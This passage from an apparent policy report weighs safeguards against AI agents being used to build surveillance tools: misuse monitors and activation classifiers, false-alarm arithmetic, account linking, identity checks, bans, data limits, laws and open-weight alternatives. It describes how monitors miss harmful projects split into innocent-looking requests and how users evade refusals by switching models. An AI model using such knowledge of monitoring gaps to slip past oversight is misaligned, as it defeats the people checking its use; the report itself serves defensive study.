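*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested misuse-monitoring systems on about 6,200 records of AI agents' work. In some of these records, users had split a harmful project into innocent-looking requests. The best systems were good at telling harmful projects from harmless ones, but all of them were poor at identifying when a split project became harmful. Timing matters because if a classifier recognises the project only after the agent has finished, the provider can ban the user, but the user already has the tool.

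Running a second language model to read every step is slow and expensive. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, instead trained a small program to read the numbers that the main model computes internally as it processes each word. They set it to flag at most 5% of a set of difficult but harmless cyber projects. At that setting, it caught 93.1% of the harmful passages in their test, compared with 72.7% for a language model that read the text. When the program ran on an extra processor, it reduced the main model's output speed by only 0.6%.

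The classifier would probably do worse on surveillance, because a face matcher is harmful only in some settings, while some cyber techniques, such as stealing passwords, are harmful in almost any. Alfano and colleagues also had a language model label the passages and left a passage unlabelled if the model's reasoning could lead to different answers. Their result is therefore weak evidence of how well the classifier handles the most ambiguous passages, which are likely to be common in surveillance projects.

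Researchers can test a classifier on recorded sessions from the agent group and from people with lawful tasks, without recruiting a new group. They should report how many surveillance projects it flags before the first working version exists. If the classifier interrupts people, researchers need a new group, because people may reword the request, try something else or give up.

### Why most alarms would be false

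Suppose 1,000 of 10 million sessions are abusive, and a classifier catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It raises 900 true alarms and 99,990 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in 100 is correct, because abuse is so rare. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) gives a rate of 0.88% for harassment in one provider's traffic. At that rate, 44% of the same classifier's alarms would be correct.

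A second check could look at the history of each flagged account. Suppose it confirms 80% of the true alarms and only 2% of the false ones. The ratio of true to false alarms is then

$$\frac{1{,}000}{9{,}999{,}000} \times \frac{0.9}{0.01} \times \frac{0.8}{0.02} = 0.36$$

The first fraction is the ratio of abusive to innocent sessions. The classifier multiplies it by 90 and the history check by another 40.

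| Checks | Abusive sessions flagged | Innocent sessions flagged | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 900 | 99,990 | 0.9% |
| With a history check that confirms 2% of false alarms | 720 | 2,000 | 26% |
| With a history check that confirms 20% of false alarms | 720 | 20,000 | 3.5% |

If a reviewer needs ten minutes for each alarm, the history check reduces the work from about 17,000 hours to about 450. But the two checks together miss 280 of the 1,000 abusive sessions, compared with 100 for the classifier alone.

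The case in the last row is a realistic danger, because both checks may flag the same innocent people. A developer of fleet software who asks about vehicle locations today probably asked about them last month too, so the account's history makes the false alarm seem correct. A new account has no history to check, and a jealous partner may need only one session.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a two-stage system that Anthropic ran on real traffic for a month without letting it block anyone. A first stage that needs little compute sent about 5.5% of the traffic to a more capable second stage, and the whole system would have refused 0.05% of requests. For 10 million requests, that would be 550,000 second checks and 5,000 refusals. These figures show that the design is practical to run, but the system was meant to stop people from defeating a model's safeguards, and the refusal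 rate doesn't show how many refusals were correct.

Providers should base their response on how likely an alarm is to be correct. Banning every account in the table's second row would remove almost three innocent users for each abuser. Asking users about their purpose, or having a person review the project, would do much less damage.

A trial is far too small to measure false alarms this rare. The 2,000 false alarms in the second row are 0.02% of the innocent sessions, and showing that a system's rate is no higher would take about 15,000 innocent sessions with no false alarms. Providers have to measure the rate on ordinary traffic, as Anthropic did, and have people check a sample of the alarms.

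### Linked sessions, identity checks and bans

Linking sessions helps a provider recognise a project spread over weeks or accounts. Anthropic does this partly by summarising large numbers of conversations and looking for patterns in the summaries. It also compares technical traces, and in one Chinese surveillance case it found a second group of accounts through infrastructure shared with the first. The builder of the Iranian malware described earlier used free accounts in 16 separate one-person organisations, so reviewing each account alone would have revealed only part of the work.

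Shared infrastructure is weak evidence by itself, since innocent people use the same office networks and VPNs. Researchers can test linking on the trial's recordings by giving a classifier either one session or everything a participant did, and comparing how many projects it recognises in each case and how early.

**Identity checks** could deter people who don't want their name attached to a project, but a provider that uses face scans for these checks creates a collection of sensitive data. The Next Web's *Anthropic's new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users* reports that the biometric data include measurements of the user's face, and that Persona, the company doing the checks, has had a security incident involving about 2,500 accessible files.

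An identity check doesn't reveal what someone intends, and a police contractor would pass it easily. It would probably work best on a jealous partner, who has the most to lose from a record of the project. A laboratory trial can't test this because the researchers already know who the participants are. The provider would have to test it by requiring the check for a random half of suspect accounts and comparing how many in each half continue the same work.

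Providers could instead check the customer's organisation. Anthropic lets cybersecurity and life science users apply for adjusted safeguards, but its usage policy lists no equivalent programme for surveillance-related work. Such a programme could serve charities that look for missing people or researchers who test face recognition for bias. However, it would favour established organisations over freelancers, and a dishonest applicant could get better access than before.

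**Restricted face recognition services** apply checks to one component of a surveillance tool. Biometric Update's *Microsoft further limits law enforcement use of its facial recognition* describes how Microsoft banned American police from one of its AI services entirely and barred police elsewhere from some uses, such as identifying people live from body cameras. Meta (2026) prohibits outside developers from using its glasses' sensors to identify people by face or voice without its approval, which it grants for uses such as accessibility apps.

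These limits can't affect a novice who uses a free face recognition library. A trial could restrict one group's agent to a service with these limits, but the result would mean little outside the laboratory unless the free libraries also became harder to get, so researchers should probably spend the money on testing another safeguard.

**Bans** end a user's access but do not disable software the user has already built, so the Malian platform kept running. For a study of attackers' techniques, Anthropic examined 832 of the accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. A count like this shows that a company enforces its rules, but to judge whether bans work, outsiders would also need to know how many banned users opened a new account or finished the project elsewhere.

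**Sharing indicators**, which are identifying details such as account names, websites and patterns of behaviour, makes it harder for banned users to move to another company. After OpenAI noticed that the people behind suspected fake political activity had returned to its service, it tipped off Anthropic, which found and removed a Kenyan propaganda operation. The operation didn't involve surveillance, but the case shows that companies can help each other find banned users who come back.

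Sharing information about banned users works best against organised groups, which reuse websites and methods. A private person who builds one tool leaves few indicators. If one provider wrongly flags someone, that person could lose access to several services. Companies should therefore share the reason for a ban and how confident they are in it, and tell each other when an appeal succeeds. They could measure the benefit of sharing by comparing how long other providers take to find banned users with and without a tip.

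### Data sources, hosts and app stores

Cutting off data is one of the few safeguards that have visibly damaged working surveillance tools, including Geofeedia and the Harvard glasses.

Limits on data are becoming more important as analysis gets cheaper. Lermen and colleagues note that the only effective way to protect older collections of supposedly anonymous records was generally not to release them. A social network can't withhold its posts from everyone, but it can limit how many each account downloads per day. The *Acceptable Use Policy* of one reseller of posts from the social network X bans building dossiers or surveillance tools and trying to identify people from public data.

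Download limits also affect academics who study social networks, and they don't prevent surveillance that uses an employer's own messages or a partner's shared phone. Researchers could test the limits in the trial's imitation social network by setting a daily limit for half of the agent group. They would compare how many accounts each participant's tool can score, since a small tool may still work under a limit.

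**Hosting companies** can remove a tool that runs on their servers. Vercel's *Acceptable Use Policy* bans using its AI services to develop face recognition databases or to infer personal characteristics from biometric data, and Vercel can suspend accounts that break the rules. Lovable can also take down a site, and the owner can appeal. But an older version of Lovable's *Terms of Service* placed no restrictions on how people used the code they generated. Taking down a site also doesn't delete copies of the tool on people's laptops. Hosting limits are more useful against vendors, whose customers need a working website, than against people who keep a tool for themselves.

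**App stores** have an advantage over a classifier that reads code because sellers advertise what their apps are for. In August, Google told developers on the Android Developers Blog (2026) that it takes action against an app advertised as able to "undress" people in pictures, even if the app can't do so. Stores could apply the same rule to apps advertised for secretly following a partner. They would need to be careful with apps for parents, because some of the same features can be lawful on a small child's phone. A store can't stop a novice who never publishes the tool. The best test of the rule is whether apps for secretly following a partner become harder to find and more expensive after enforcement begins.

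### Laws that providers can build on

Some surveillance is already illegal, which gives providers a firmer basis for refusing to help. OpenAI's *Complying with the EU AI Act's prohibited practices requirements* summarises several bans in the European Union's AI Act:

- building or expanding face recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet or security cameras
- inferring emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons
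- using biometric data to infer race, political opinions, religion or certain other traits, with some exceptions
- identifying people live and at a distance in public places for law enforcement, with some exceptions
- predicting whether someone will commit a crime from profiling or personality traits alone

OpenAI's own usage rules are similar, but some are broader. For example, its ban on live identification in public isn't limited to the police.

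The Act leaves large gaps in its coverage of the three tools in the trial. Its ban on indiscriminately collecting pictures from the web doesn't cover a shop that matches its customers against 40 photographs. The European Commission's guidelines limit the ban on inferring emotions to biometric data such as faces and voices, so scoring written messages probably falls outside it. None of the bans specifically covers location profiling. The Act also exempts most purely personal use and systems used only for national security, so it doesn't apply to many jealous partners and intelligence services.

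Other laws, including European data protection law and national laws on stalking and interception, fill some of these gaps. Illinois's biometric privacy law carries penalties of $1,000 to $5,000 per violation, according to The Next Web. An agent could tell an Illinois shopkeeper about these penalties before writing a face recognition program, and the warning might persuade a careless but law-abiding person to get consent or choose another tool.

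Laws against surveillance don't necessarily require an AI company to look for it, so the company has to decide how much to monitor. Whether a project is legal can also depend on the country.

### Lawful users and their privacy

Journalists, researchers and victims of abuse also need some surveillance tools. A reporter may want to identify soldiers in a video of a killing, and those soldiers won't consent. Anthropic exempts journalism only if the work isn't "used for the purposes prohibited above", which include tracking people without consent, so the exemption may not help the reporter. A separate rule against unmasking anonymous people applies only if the user wants to harass, intimidate, surveil or harm them. Applying a similar test of purpose to the other rules would protect more journalism, but it would also reward people who lie about their purpose.

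Verified access could help journalists at established organisations, but a freelancer may have no employer to vouch for them, and a victim of abuse may be afraid to upload identity documents. Providers should let people get defensive help, such as finding a tracker on their own phone or car, without an identity check. Researchers should include these tasks when they measure how much a safeguard hinders legitimate users.

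Monitoring users to prevent surveillance is also surveillance, because a company has to scan all 10 million sessions to find the 1,000 abusive ones in the example. Even with the history check, reviewers would look into the accounts behind 2,000 innocent sessions, which may contain private messages, business plans or the names of confidential sources.

A provider can reduce the intrusion by having software do the first checks, deleting scores that lead to no further action, and letting human reviewers read a project only after two separate alarms. A classifier like the one Alfano and colleagues built helps because it produces only a score. These measures don't fully answer the objection, since users still have to trust the provider to follow them. The objection is strongest against identity checks, which collect new information about people, and weakest against protective defaults, which collect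 none.

### Government customers

A government may argue that the law allows it to monitor people without their consent. Anthropic can adapt its rules by contract to the legal powers of some government customers, if it thinks the remaining safeguards are adequate. OpenAI requires customers to get its approval for police, intelligence and national security work, and says that even approved customers must not use its tools for mass domestic surveillance or to avoid legal oversight.

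Keeping such a limit can hurt a provider. According to ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026), an entry on a site that tracks company policies, the US Department of Defense designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in February, after the company refused to drop its bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A smaller provider that depended on government contracts might have dropped its bans.

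Legal authority also has limits. In Mali, disclosing some of the records required a court order, so working for the state didn't make the whole platform lawful. A provider could ask which law permits a project, who approves each search and how a court can check the records, then write the answers into the contract. The provider should insist on these terms before the engineering starts, because they are hard to enforce once the customer runs the finished software on its own machines.

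Trials with novices cannot test these contracts, but outside auditors could compare a sample of a customer's searches with the legal approvals if the customer agrees in advance.

### Open-weight models and friction

Determined users can move to an open-weight model, and some already have, according to Axios. A trial that doesn't let participants switch therefore overestimates how much a refusal prevents.

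Suppose 80% of novices succeed with the normal agent, 50% with an open-weight agent and 20% with the web alone. The safeguard stops all of them from using the normal agent, after which 60% switch to the open-weight one and 40% go back to the web. Their overall success rate is

$$0.6 \times 50\% + 0.4 \times 20\% = 38\%$$

A trial that prohibited switching would measure a 60-point fall in the share of novices who succeed, from 80% to 20%. With switching allowed, the fall is 42 points. If open-weight agents improve until 75% of novices succeed with them, the fall shrinks to 27 points.

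Friction can still have a large effect on novices, because they may give up at each extra step. They have to learn that another model exists, get it running on their own computer or find a company that hosts it, and connect it to an agent. An expert may do this in an hour. Anthropic's usage data showed that people new to a task abandoned troubled sessions much more often than others. Small obstacles therefore plausibly stop many novices, but nobody has measured this for surveillance tools. The effect will fade if installing an open-weight agent becomes as easy as installing any other app.

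The trial could measure friction directly by adding a group whose agent refuses the task. Participants in this group could use any open-weight model they can find, and researchers should record who switches, how long switching takes and who gives up. Participants shouldn't get instructions for switching, since working out how to do it is part of the friction.

Developers of open-weight models can set rules too. Google's *Health AI Developer Foundations Prohibited Use Policy* bars tracking people without their consent, and it also covers models derived from Google's. Google can't see what happens on a private computer, but a company that hosts such a model can monitor its own customers. Alfano and colleagues built their classifier into two common programs for running language models, so a host could use a similar classifier if someone trained one for the model it hosts.

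### Ranking the measures by their evidence

The ranking below reflects how well existing evidence shows that each measure prevents or limits surveillance. The ranking is a judgement, and a measure near the bottom may turn out to work well when tested.

| Rank | Measure | Reason for its place |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Limits at data sources | Damaged real surveillance products, though in only a few known cases |
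| 2 | Trained refusals | Many tests on surveillance requests; effective mainly when the abuse is obvious |
| 3 | Project classifiers | Good detection in other areas, but no published test on surveillance projects |
| 4 | Linked sessions, bans and shared indicators | Real cases of discovery and removal, but unknown rates of return |
| 5 | Restricted face services, hosts and app stores | Clear powers to cut people off, but few measured results |
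| 6 | Identity and customer checks | A plausible deterrent with no measured effect on surveillance |
| 7 | Questions about purpose | Models can ask them, but nobody knows how abusers respond |
| 8 | Protective defaults | No direct evidence |
| 9 | Usage rules alone | No evidence of deterrence, though bans and refusals depend on them |

AI companies don't control the top measure, and it has the least effect on people who already have the data, such as employers and jealous partners. For these builders, a provider's best candidate is probably a project classifier that triggers a question about the user's purpose. Neither the classifier nor the question is reliable enough to justify an automatic ban, but a false alarm would take only a minute of an innocent user's time. A provider that can afford only one new group in the trial should use it to test this combination.
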